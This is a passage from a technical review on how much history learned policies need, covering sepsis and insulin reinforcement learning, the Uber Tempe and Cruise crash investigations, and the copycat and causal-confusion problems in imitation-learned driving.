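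With the original timing, the two algorithms designed to improve on the clinician clearly did so. With four-hour windows, every agent did worse than the clinician, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original timing. Nearly all test runs of the copying agents trained on binned data ended early because the virtual patient's glucose reached a dangerous extreme. All these agents had an LSTM, so they could remember earlier windows, but they couldn't recover the order of events within a window because binning had removed it.

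Off-policy evaluation failed to detect the problem. Frost and colleagues used *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a network on the recorded data to predict the return of a new policy. Its predictions were fairly accurate with the original timing, but with binned data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. If a certain dose appears to lead to good glucose levels in the records, the agent learns to give it, and the evaluation, trained on the same records, predicts that it will work.

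The interpolated data also misrepresented how often the clinician made decisions, and most agents trained on them failed to beat the clinician. Yet the evaluation remained fairly accurate. The false optimism therefore seems to come from averaging and misordering events, not from the regular schedule alone.

The cause of the drop in performance is less certain. An agent trained on four-hour windows learns from average readings to choose a dose for the next four hours. In the simulator, it received current readings and made decisions at most two hours apart. Some of the 60% drop may come from this mismatch, and the loss could be smaller on a ward that consulted the policy every four hours. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may also exaggerate the effect, because its patients have few measurements and the gaps between decisions are random. On a real ward, the gaps depend partly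 on how ill the patient is.

### Shorter steps and natural timing

A shorter step would reduce some of these distortions, and Sun and Tang tested whether it leads to better sepsis policies. They prepared four versions of the records from 18,377 intensive-care stays, with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The state came from a recurrent encoder of a kind Killian and colleagues had also tested. To compare the policies fairly, they tested each one at every step length. On one-hour records, for example, a four-hour policy repeated its choice for four steps.

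The learning algorithm considered only treatments that a doctor might plausibly have given. In one setup, it identified these treatments from the most similar patients in the data. The table shows how those policies scored on one-hour test records. A score of 100 would mean that every patient survived, and the doctors scored 94.1.

| Step used in training | Estimated return | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
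|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5–97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1–98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0–99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6–96.4 | 50 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients on whom an estimate depends. It is small because Sun and Tang used weighted importance sampling, and few patients' actual treatment closely matched the policy's choices. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but the highest score in the table depends on the equivalent of only 26.

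Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable policies overall in this setup. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap. On four-hour test records, the four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. In a second setup, where a neural network judged which treatments were plausible, no step length was consistently best. Sun and Tang also paired each window's readings with the treatment in the next window, so causal inversion could have affected every policy and score.

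The alternative is to keep the original times. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) is a dataset that does this for 376,310 insulin decisions in 12,209 intensive-care patients. Its state is a list of up to 400 events from the past seven days, each with a value and the number of minutes since it occurred. An agent can therefore tell how old a reading is and the order in which events happened. Any infusion still running appears again at the end of the list, so the 400-event limit never removes it.

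Hospital records rarely note a decision to leave treatment unchanged. Frost and Harris solve this by treating every glucose measurement as a decision point, because that is when a clinician would likely ask for advice. They check whether the insulin rate changed between five minutes before the measurement and 30 minutes after it, or less if the next measurement came sooner.

Irregular steps also require a change to the return. In a *semi-Markov decision process*, the time between decisions can vary, and the discount depends on that time. Frost and Harris compared this with the usual fixed discount, using the same records and network. With the fixed discount, rewards after the next decision counted for 95% as much, whether that decision came ten minutes or four hours later. With a discount of 0.999 per minute, they counted for 99% as much after ten minutes and 79% after four hours.

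This change alone led to policies with different estimated returns, and the highest estimate came from an agent with the time-based discount. But these estimates also come from recorded data, so they don't show which policy would be better for patients. Natural timing doesn't remove confounding either because, as Frost and Harris note, doctors also respond to what they see at the bedside, which may never enter the record.

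### How much history predicts a doctor's choice

None of these studies shows how much of the past a state needs. In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the past a model needs to predict what doctors do, a related question that recorded data can answer. They compared eight representations of history on four medical tasks. For the sepsis task, they used data from 20,932 patients and applied the AI Clinician's preprocessing.

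The table shows the AUROC for sepsis, as a percentage, for a simple model (logistic regression) and a neural network. The totals are sums of each patient's past readings and treatments.

| What the model received | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Current readings | 82.1 | 84.1 |
| Totals | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| Previous action | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Current readings and previous action | 91.3 | 94.7 |
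| Current readings, previous action and totals | 91.9 | 95.3 |
| The same, plus one earlier step | 92.2 | 95.5 |
| The same, plus two earlier steps | 92.3 | 95.5 |

A recurrent network given the full history scored 95.7, barely more than the network given a few hand-picked features. Most of the benefit of history came from the previous action, which on its own predicted the doctors' next choice better than all the current readings together.

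This is probably because doctors often continue a treatment. If, for example, they keep the same doses at 85% of steps, a model that always repeats the last action is right 85% of the time without using any data on the patient's condition. But it is wrong every time a doctor changes a dose. Driving policies can learn the same shortcut, known in that field as the copycat problem.

Matsson and colleagues looked for this weakness by grouping the sepsis patients by how fast their NEWS2 score was changing. In the two groups with the fastest change, one improving and one deteriorating, logistic regression with only the previous action had an AUROC about 9% and 11% lower than a neural network with the full history. In two slower groups, the gap was about 7%. With only the current readings, the gap was smaller in the fast groups, at about 12%, than in the slow ones, at about 14%. So the previous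 action was least useful for the fastest-changing patients, though it still predicted better than the readings alone. It also predicted treatment poorly early on, when there was little to continue, but became a good predictor later.

Different decisions depend on different parts of the past. For rheumatoid arthritis, logistic regression scored 61.7 with current readings and 94.7 with the previous treatment, since patients tend to stay on the same drug for a long time. For the decision to order a brain scan in suspected Alzheimer's disease, using the previous action gave a score of only 53.9, barely better than chance. Adding the totals to the current readings and the previous action raised the score from 56.8 to 65.3.

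We can learn little about trends from these results. Matsson and colleagues didn't test features such as the change in a vital sign, but suggest doing so in future work. A logistic regression can calculate a change once it has two consecutive readings, and adding an earlier step raised the sepsis score by only 0.3. But four-hour windows hide faster changes. And a trend that doctors overlook won't help predict what they do, even if considering it would have led to a better decision.

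Predicting doctors' choices matters for off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance weighting, divides by the probability of the doctors choosing each treatment they gave, and multiplies the results over the whole stay. If a model with a good state gives the doctors' actual choices a probability of 0.8 at each step, the product over 13 steps is $(1/0.8)^{13} \approx 18$. If a cruder state lowers the probability to 0.7, the product is about 103. Weights this large make the estimate depend on very few patients. In the arthritis data, Matsson and colleagues found that the products grew much faster with a crude summary of history than with a detailed one.

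### A policy that follows the last dose

A learned policy can also depend on the previous treatment. Gross trained a neural network to treat the simulated patients in ICU-Sepsis and examined it with COOL-MC, a tool that calculates the exact probability of events in a model under a given policy. In ICU-Sepsis, a policy's survival rate can range from 63.3% to 87.5%, and the trained network matched the maximum.

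Gross then removed the network's 47 inputs one at a time and recalculated the survival rate. The rate fell most when the removed input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. In a second test, Gross shuffled the values of each input between states and checked how often the recommended treatment changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely regardless of the patient's condition, and that this strategy might fail outside the benchmark.

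That reading is plausible, but the evidence comes from one network with an unusual training method. The network first learned to copy the best policy for the benchmark's 716 states. During further training, a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal choice. To succeed, the network only had to tell 716 fixed sets of numbers apart, and the previous fluid dose may have been just a convenient way to do so. A policy trained directly on patients' records might rely on other inputs.

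The result also shows that a high score reveals little about how a policy makes its decisions. The previous dose is one of the few pieces of history in the state, but it covers only four hours, so it can't replace the running totals that Lu and colleagues added. If a hospital followed the policy, the previous dose would often be one the policy had recommended, so one mistaken dose could lead to another.

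## Driving software that loses track of how objects have moved

A hospital record shows which patient each reading belongs to, but driving software has to work out which object each position belongs to. Its sensors report positions many times a second without linking a new position to the same object's earlier ones. If the software gets this link wrong or discards it, it loses the object's history, even if every measurement is still in the log.

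### From positions to a path

A camera frame records where things are at one instant. It can hint at motion, such as through brake lights or a walker's stride, but it doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it hardly registers the motion of a person crossing its beam at a right angle.

Many driving systems get the missing speed from a *tracker*. The software detects objects in each frame and matches each one to an object from earlier frames, for example the one whose predicted position is closest. It then estimates speed and direction from the matched positions and predicts each object's path.

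Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the lane that a car is driving in:

| Time | Distance from the car's lane |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 6.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.6 m |

She has covered 1.4 metres in one second. At that speed she will enter the lane $4.6 / 1.4 \approx 3.3$ seconds after the last reading. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, she will leave it 5.8 seconds after that reading. A car 60 metres away travelling at 15 metres per second will reach her path after 4 seconds, when she is still in the lane, so it has to slow down.

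The pedestrian's last position alone doesn't show how fast she is moving or when she will cross the lane. A distance of 4.6 metres also fits someone standing still, who will never enter the lane, and someone running at 4 metres per second, who will have crossed it after 2 seconds.

A new track needs time before it gives a reliable speed. If each position has an independent error of 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart is uncertain by about 1.4 metres per second, which is as fast as the pedestrian is walking. If the positions are a second apart, the uncertainty falls to 0.14 metres per second. Software that discards a track and starts again therefore can't determine for a while whether a person is walking or standing.

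Suppose a parked van hides the pedestrian after the third reading. If the software deletes her track, its state shows an empty road. If it leaves her at her last position, its state never shows her reaching the lane. If it moves her along at her last known speed, it places her 1.8 metres from the lane two seconds later. This last estimate is probably the best, but it becomes less accurate with time. A speed error of 0.3 metres per second becomes a position error of 0.6 metres after two seconds, and she may have stopped behind the van. If the software keeps hidden people in its state for too long, it will brake for people who have already left.

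Tracking how objects have moved doesn't help with a person the car has never seen. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who ran out between queued vehicles, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives no cause and no information on whether the car had detected the child earlier, so the crash isn't yet evidence about tracking.

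### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with a human operator in the driver's seat.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to keep following that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

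When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The final accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how often this happened:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
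| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that. Most times it changed her class, it treated her as a stationary object. When it kept the same class long enough to build a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

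The delay mattered because the software limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase it by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was 42 metres from her about 2.2 seconds before impact, 3.4 seconds after its sensors first detected her. The software detected the emergency a second later, with about 22 metres left.

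The software then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in for emergencies so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. By then, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

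### How much the lost history explains

The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions. The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history whenever it reclassified her, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. These faults made each other worse, because the software could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

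Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. The software used some history at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact and still predicted travel along the lane. Those histories were very short, and a longer one might have made her sideways movement clear. But the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes might still have overridden that evidence.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. It then simulated the crash with a newer version of the software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before that time, and avoided hitting her. But the new version also classified her correctly and had different rules for emergencies, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the retained history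 contributed.

The Board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. As contributing factors, the Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against operator complacency, all of which it blamed on a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board did not name the software as the probable cause, but addressed its failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path in a separate finding, where it criticised Uber for not managing the risk from known limitations.

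Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system on. The system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic, but they suggest that a separate safety system could have made up for much of what the tracker lost.

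### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then almost immediately began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis of the causes by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

The car had plenty of history on the pedestrian. It first detected her 38 seconds before hitting her, classified her correctly, and followed her as she crossed the car's own lane and stopped in the Nissan's. By then, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software compared those paths only with the car's own route and did not account for the possibility that the two might hit each other.

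The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise car was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculates that this was also the last moment when a brake command could have avoided contact. The car sent that command about half a second later, after detecting occupied space ahead but without an accurate track of what was there.

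After the impact, the software used the object's track from just before the collision to work out where the car had been hit. By then the pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car. The software classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

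Exponent identifies this mistake about the side of the impact as the root cause of the second movement. The inaccurate track contributed to it, but the intermittent classification did not, because the software responded to any collision with something other than a vehicle as if the car had hit a pedestrian. A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, so it looked for another place.

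Exponent's analysis supports the explanation that the car pulled over because it tracked the pedestrian badly in the last moments and got her position wrong. It does not support the simpler explanation that the car had forgotten her. The wording of the later recall fits the tracking explanation. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because they might pull over after a collision when they should stay still, and said this could happen with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

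Using the same investigation, Koopman (2024) goes further in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, arguing that the car behaved as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. Because the car had recent data suggesting that someone had been struck and then lost to tracking, Koopman argues, it should have needed at least approval from remote staff before moving again. The car's left-hand camera also showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them.

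Exponent explains why the software pulled over, given how Cruise had designed it. Koopman criticises the design itself for letting a track from the last instant determine what the car did when the previous three seconds pointed to a person on the ground nearby. The car would probably have stayed still if it had followed a rule against moving when a nearby pedestrian disappears and the car then hits something. But nobody has published a test of how well such a rule works or how often it would leave cars blocking traffic unnecessarily.

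### Memory for hidden road users

End-to-end planners can lose track of other road users even when a neural network carries information about them from one moment to the next, without a separate rule for resetting tracks. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a scene in which one vehicle completely hides another road user. SparseDrive, an existing planner, drops the hidden road user from its representation and plans a route across the path that road user later takes. BeyondSight keeps an estimate of the hidden road user's position and leaves more room.

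One picture could be a lucky choice, so Papais also evaluated 600 cases in which a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the planned route over the next four seconds. The results suggested that memory helps most when the hidden road user matters to the plan. Choosing these cases was sensible because even a large benefit could disappear in an average over all driving, most of which involves nobody hidden nearby.

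*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) describes a planner that keeps short written descriptions of the scene as its memory. In one example, a crosswalk sign hides a pedestrian almost completely in the current image. The memory holds four descriptions, from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds ago, and the older ones mention a pedestrian crossing from right to left. From these, the planner can infer that someone is there and which way they are going. But the descriptions don't include numerical speeds or distances, so the planner can't use them to calculate a crossing time as the tracker did above.

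### One frame or several

It is harder to establish how much history a planner needs in general. Many comparisons are *open-loop*, meaning the planner proposes a route for a recorded scene and researchers compare it with what the human driver and other road users did next. The car never follows the proposed route, so a small mistake can't lead to a worse situation. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the plan and the planner has to respond to the results.

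*Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the history in an open-loop test. Its planner, StableDrive, replans every half second and can take its earlier plans into account. The figures are averages over forecasts of one to six seconds.

| Earlier plans used | Distance from the human driver's route | Plans that overlap another road user | Disagreement between successive plans |
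|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.66% | 0.85 m |
| 2 | 1.27 m | 0.83% | 0.93 m |
| 4 | 1.24 m | 0.87% | 0.89 m |

One earlier plan was enough here, and more made all three measures worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to old plans becoming outdated. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second when the traffic ahead begins to slow. A plan that assumed a steady speed has the car travel 30 metres in three seconds. If the car instead brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it covers only 16.5 metres, so a planner that stays close to the old plan could drive into the vehicle in front.

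Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They started from MomAD, an earlier planner that always gives some weight to its previous plan, and added a component that can reduce that weight when the situation changes. The average collision rate fell from 0.85% to 0.70% across all scenes, and from 3.1% to about 2.0% on scenes in which the car was changing speed. The size of the second drop is uncertain because that group has only 176 cases with an earlier plan to reuse.

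These results don't show that a single camera frame is enough. Even the StableDrive version with the shortest history uses one earlier plan, which was influenced by the plan before it, so older information can still affect the current plan, much as it does in a recurrent network. The history also consists of the planner's own predictions, which can be wrong in ways that a record of a pedestrian's past positions cannot. An open-loop test also doesn't show whether a planner is using the car's own past speed as a shortcut, a common problem in systems that imitate human drivers.

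Closed-loop results do less to isolate the effect of memory. *MomADv2* (2026) keeps only the parts of MomAD's history that seem reliable. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, this raised MomAD's driving score from 47.91 to 52.32 and the share of routes it completed successfully from 18.11% to 24.24%. MomAD already had a memory, so this supports choosing history carefully but doesn't show what a planner would lose without any. The best score reported for MomADv2 was 78.82, so differences in the rest of the planner may affect the score much more than filtering the history, which added 4.4 points.

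StableDrive also scored 42.6 on the hardest version of NAVSIM, compared with a previous best of 36.9. NAVSIM is a benchmark that comes closer to a closed loop by adding follow-up scenes near where the first plan would have taken the car. But these scores compare whole planners that differ in many ways. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) warns that such a planner's final score can't show whether a gain came from a better representation, different candidate routes, a change in how the planner ranks them or a quirk of the test.

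A fairer closed-loop test would train the same planner with one frame and with several, and report results separately for scenes with hidden road users. Half a second of history may be enough to follow a visible car, because the planner can keep re-estimating its speed, but it won't include a pedestrian who has been behind a van for three seconds. The planner would need either older frames or a state that has kept track of her.

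## Why more history can make a driving policy worse

The planner that Liu and colleagues tested did worse when it reused more of its own earlier plans, probably because those plans were out of date. A longer history can also make a policy worse even when everything in it is correct. For about twenty years, researchers have reported that a driving policy given more of the past often predicts an expert driver's actions better but drives worse.

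### How copying beats driving

Most of these policies come from *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert doing the task. The simplest form is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict what the expert did at each moment from what the expert observed. The network gets no reward and does no driving during training.

A driver's actions change slowly, so someone who is pressing the accelerator now was almost certainly pressing it a moment ago. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this in CARLA100, which contains 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in the CARLA simulator. On a scale from −1 to 1, the steering and acceleration command changed by less than about 0.03 in 69% of steps and by more than about 0.3 in only 9%.

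A history usually reveals the last action even if the designers leave it out of the input. For example, if the road shifts less between the last two camera frames than between the two before them, the driver is probably braking. A network can therefore work out the last action and predict it again. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named this the *copycat problem*. Wen, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect it when actions change slowly and the history makes the last one easy to recover.

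Suppose the expert repeats the previous action in 95 of every 100 frames. A policy that always copies the previous action is right 95% of the time, but it misses every change, including every time the expert starts to brake. A second policy uses only the current view of the road and is right 94% of the time, including in the frames where the expert starts to brake. The second policy would be a much safer driver, but training favours the first because its average error is lower. Testing both on other recordings of the same expert would also rank the first policy higher.

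In recordings of an expert driving, a policy that copies the previous action brakes only one frame after the expert does, because the expert's braking is in the history by then. On the road, the history contains the policy's own actions instead of the expert's, so a policy that starts out accelerating keeps accelerating.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a rough rule for when this happens. Training prefers copying if

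$$\text{share of frames where the action changes} < \text{prediction error of the best driver},$$

which is 5% against 6% in the example. Recording more frames per second makes copying more attractive. If twice as many frames cover the same drive, the number of changes stays the same and their share falls to 2.5%. Scenes that are hard to interpret have a similar effect because they raise the error on the right-hand side. The rule isn't rigorous, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A third policy might copy the last action unless something on the road calls for a change, and it would beat both of the others.

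### Better predictions, worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a broader problem that includes copying. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which works well on the recordings and fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. This is *causal confusion*, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The last action can mislead a network in the same way as the light.

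As evidence, de Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's driving results from a realistic video game. Two policies had the same network design and saw the scene from above, but only one also received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
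| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's driving better but drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. The difference in collisions is less certain because the count varied widely between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 with history). This history also contained only the car's own path, so the policy could use it to infer the car's last action but not how others had been moving. That made the shortcut available without much of the information that makes history useful.

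De Haan and colleagues then produced the problem on purpose by printing the player's previous action as a number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy trained with this number predicted the expert's moves better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played.

In their 2020 paper, Wen and colleagues tested whether imitators were copying their previous actions in six simulated robots that observed the positions of their joints but not the speeds. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. If an imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's. This was true for all six robots, and for a one-legged hopping robot the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. One walking robot fell over because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it.

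Five of the six robots still earned more reward with history than with a single observation. A policy can benefit from knowing its speed even while copying hurts it, so an improvement after adding history doesn't rule out the copycat problem.

### Cars that stop and don't start again

A policy can learn the shortcut from the current speed, without a long history. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies that received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so the policy can learn that zero speed means no throttle. It then stops at a red light and stays there after the light turns green, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*.

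As the training data increased from 2 hours to 100, a larger share of test drives failed because the car made no attempt to move for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In most conditions, the policies drove best with only ten hours of data. Recordings of ordinary driving consist mainly of frames in which nothing changes, so adding more of them strengthens the link the policy learns between standing still and staying still.

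As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed. This encourages it to represent things that affect speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

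A policy can also avoid inertia by pressing the accelerator more often, but it may then hit the car in front. For this reason, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, add the two failure rates together. Their method compresses an overhead view into 128 variables and keeps only those whose past values help predict the car's next speed, which left two. Compared with earlier methods, inertia fell by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. However, a shortcut also helps predict speed, so this selection method can't guarantee that the variables it keeps are real causes. Two variables may also be too few to represent an unusual hazard.

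### Taking the shortcut away

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the policy should ignore. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. To choose a subset, they either test the network with different subsets while driving and keep the one that earns the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. Both options need more than recordings of the expert. The method is also hard to use with camera images, because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets.

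Wen and colleagues' 2020 method learns from recordings alone and hides the last action from the policy. An encoder turns the history into a list of numbers, from which a decoder predicts the next action. A third network, the adversary, predicts the last action from the same list, and training rewards the encoder when that prediction is wrong. But the last action and the next are usually almost the same, so hiding one completely would hide the other. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action. Hiding what the two actions have in common then doesn't make the adversary less accurate, so the encoder removes only what is specific to the last one. They also add noise to the list, which discourages the encoder from passing on unnecessary detail.

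The method more than doubled the walking robot's reward, from 592 to 1,296, although the expert earned 2,428. Its policies predicted the expert's next action less accurately. For the hopping robot, the version without added noise had about ten times the prediction error of the plain history policy, but still earned more reward. The method gave no significant improvement with camera images.

In 2021, Wen and colleagues tried giving more weight to the frames where the action changes. They trained a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. Where it made a large error, the expert had probably reacted to something new. They then trained the driving policy in the usual way but counted those frames more heavily. Suppose each change counts ten times in the example with 95 repeated actions. The copier's five mistakes then count as 50 out of 145, an error of 34%, while the policy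 that watches the road still has an error of 6%.

The table shows the share of successful drives in dense traffic in CARLA. The history contains six past frames.

| What the policy received | Current speed included | Current speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Current and past frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Current and past frames, changes weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy knew its speed, adding past frames made it perform worse than it did with a single frame, and weighting only brought performance back to the single-frame level. Without the speed, past frames nearly tripled the success rate. Wen and colleagues suggest that the car's own speed was the main fact missing from a single image in these tests. The same six frames can help or harm depending on what else the state contains. In a test with more hidden road users, past frames might have helped even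 with the speed included.

Giving more weight to frames where the action changes reduces some accuracy on ordinary frames. With very heavy weights, the policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. The method could also give high weights to recording errors, since a sudden wrong label looks like a change of action.

Chuang and colleagues instead train part of the network to predict the *change* in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. This part, the memory stream, receives the current and past frames. When the expert repeats its last action, the correct change is zero whatever that action was, so copying it doesn't help. A second part, the policy stream, receives the current frame and the memory stream's internal features $m_t$, and predicts the action itself. Chuang and colleagues block the policy stream's training signal from reaching the memory stream, where it could bring back the copying shortcut.

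The aim is for $m_t$ to contain as much as possible about the next action that the last action doesn't already reveal. In information theory, this quantity is $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$. With $r_t$ for the change in action, Chuang and colleagues prove that

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The data fix the first term on the right. The second shrinks as the memory stream gets better at predicting the change, which raises the guaranteed minimum.

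With the speed withheld, the method succeeded on 52 of 100 drives in dense traffic, compared with 42 for weighted frames, 34 for plain history and 13 for a single frame. The method loses information about the current scene, because little in the training makes the memory stream retain it. A car driven by the memory stream alone failed every time.

It is less clear whether removing the last action explains the gain. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the last action itself, which should make copying easy, the policy still succeeded on 47 drives. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having two separate streams.

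### Replacing the past with copies of the present

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. A policy that copies its past behavior would then stay stopped even on a clear road, where a good driver would set off.

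The plain history policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the weighted-frame policy in 23.0%, and the two-stream policy in 16.2%. These switches are stronger evidence of copying than a low success rate, because only the past changed.

Chuang and colleagues count every switch as an error and say that nothing in these scenes required a stop. But they selected the moments by the car's speed and the policy's choice, so some scenes may have included a vehicle ahead. Repeating frames makes that vehicle look stationary too, and a policy that uses history properly might brake for it. A low score doesn't prove good driving either. A policy that sees only the current frame would score 0%, because the test doesn't change its input, yet it drove the worst of all.

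### The car's own motion as a shortcut

From 2023, much of the debate was about *ego status*, which means the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a planner with no view of the road. Its only input is 21 numbers that give the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, it scored about as well as planners with cameras. The command also revealed part of the path the planner had to predict, because it depended on where the car went in the next three seconds.

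*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that ego status also dominates the plans of models with cameras, and that these models make less use of the images. Open-loop tests hide this problem because the recorded car is always moving as the human driver chose, so a planner that continues that motion is usually close to the right route.

Newer benchmarks make this harder, but not all prevent it. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, report that a simple network with only ego status scores 66.4 on the first version of NAVSIM, while a leading planner with cameras scores 93.7. They then replaced that planner's view of the current scene with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features could show the road layout but not where other cars were now, and the planner still scored 91.1. When it stopped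 correctly at a red light or crosswalk, the car was usually already braking at the start of the test. NAVSIM checks only the next four seconds, so continuing to brake was enough. The same change lowered performance much more on Bench2Drive, where the car has to drive whole routes.

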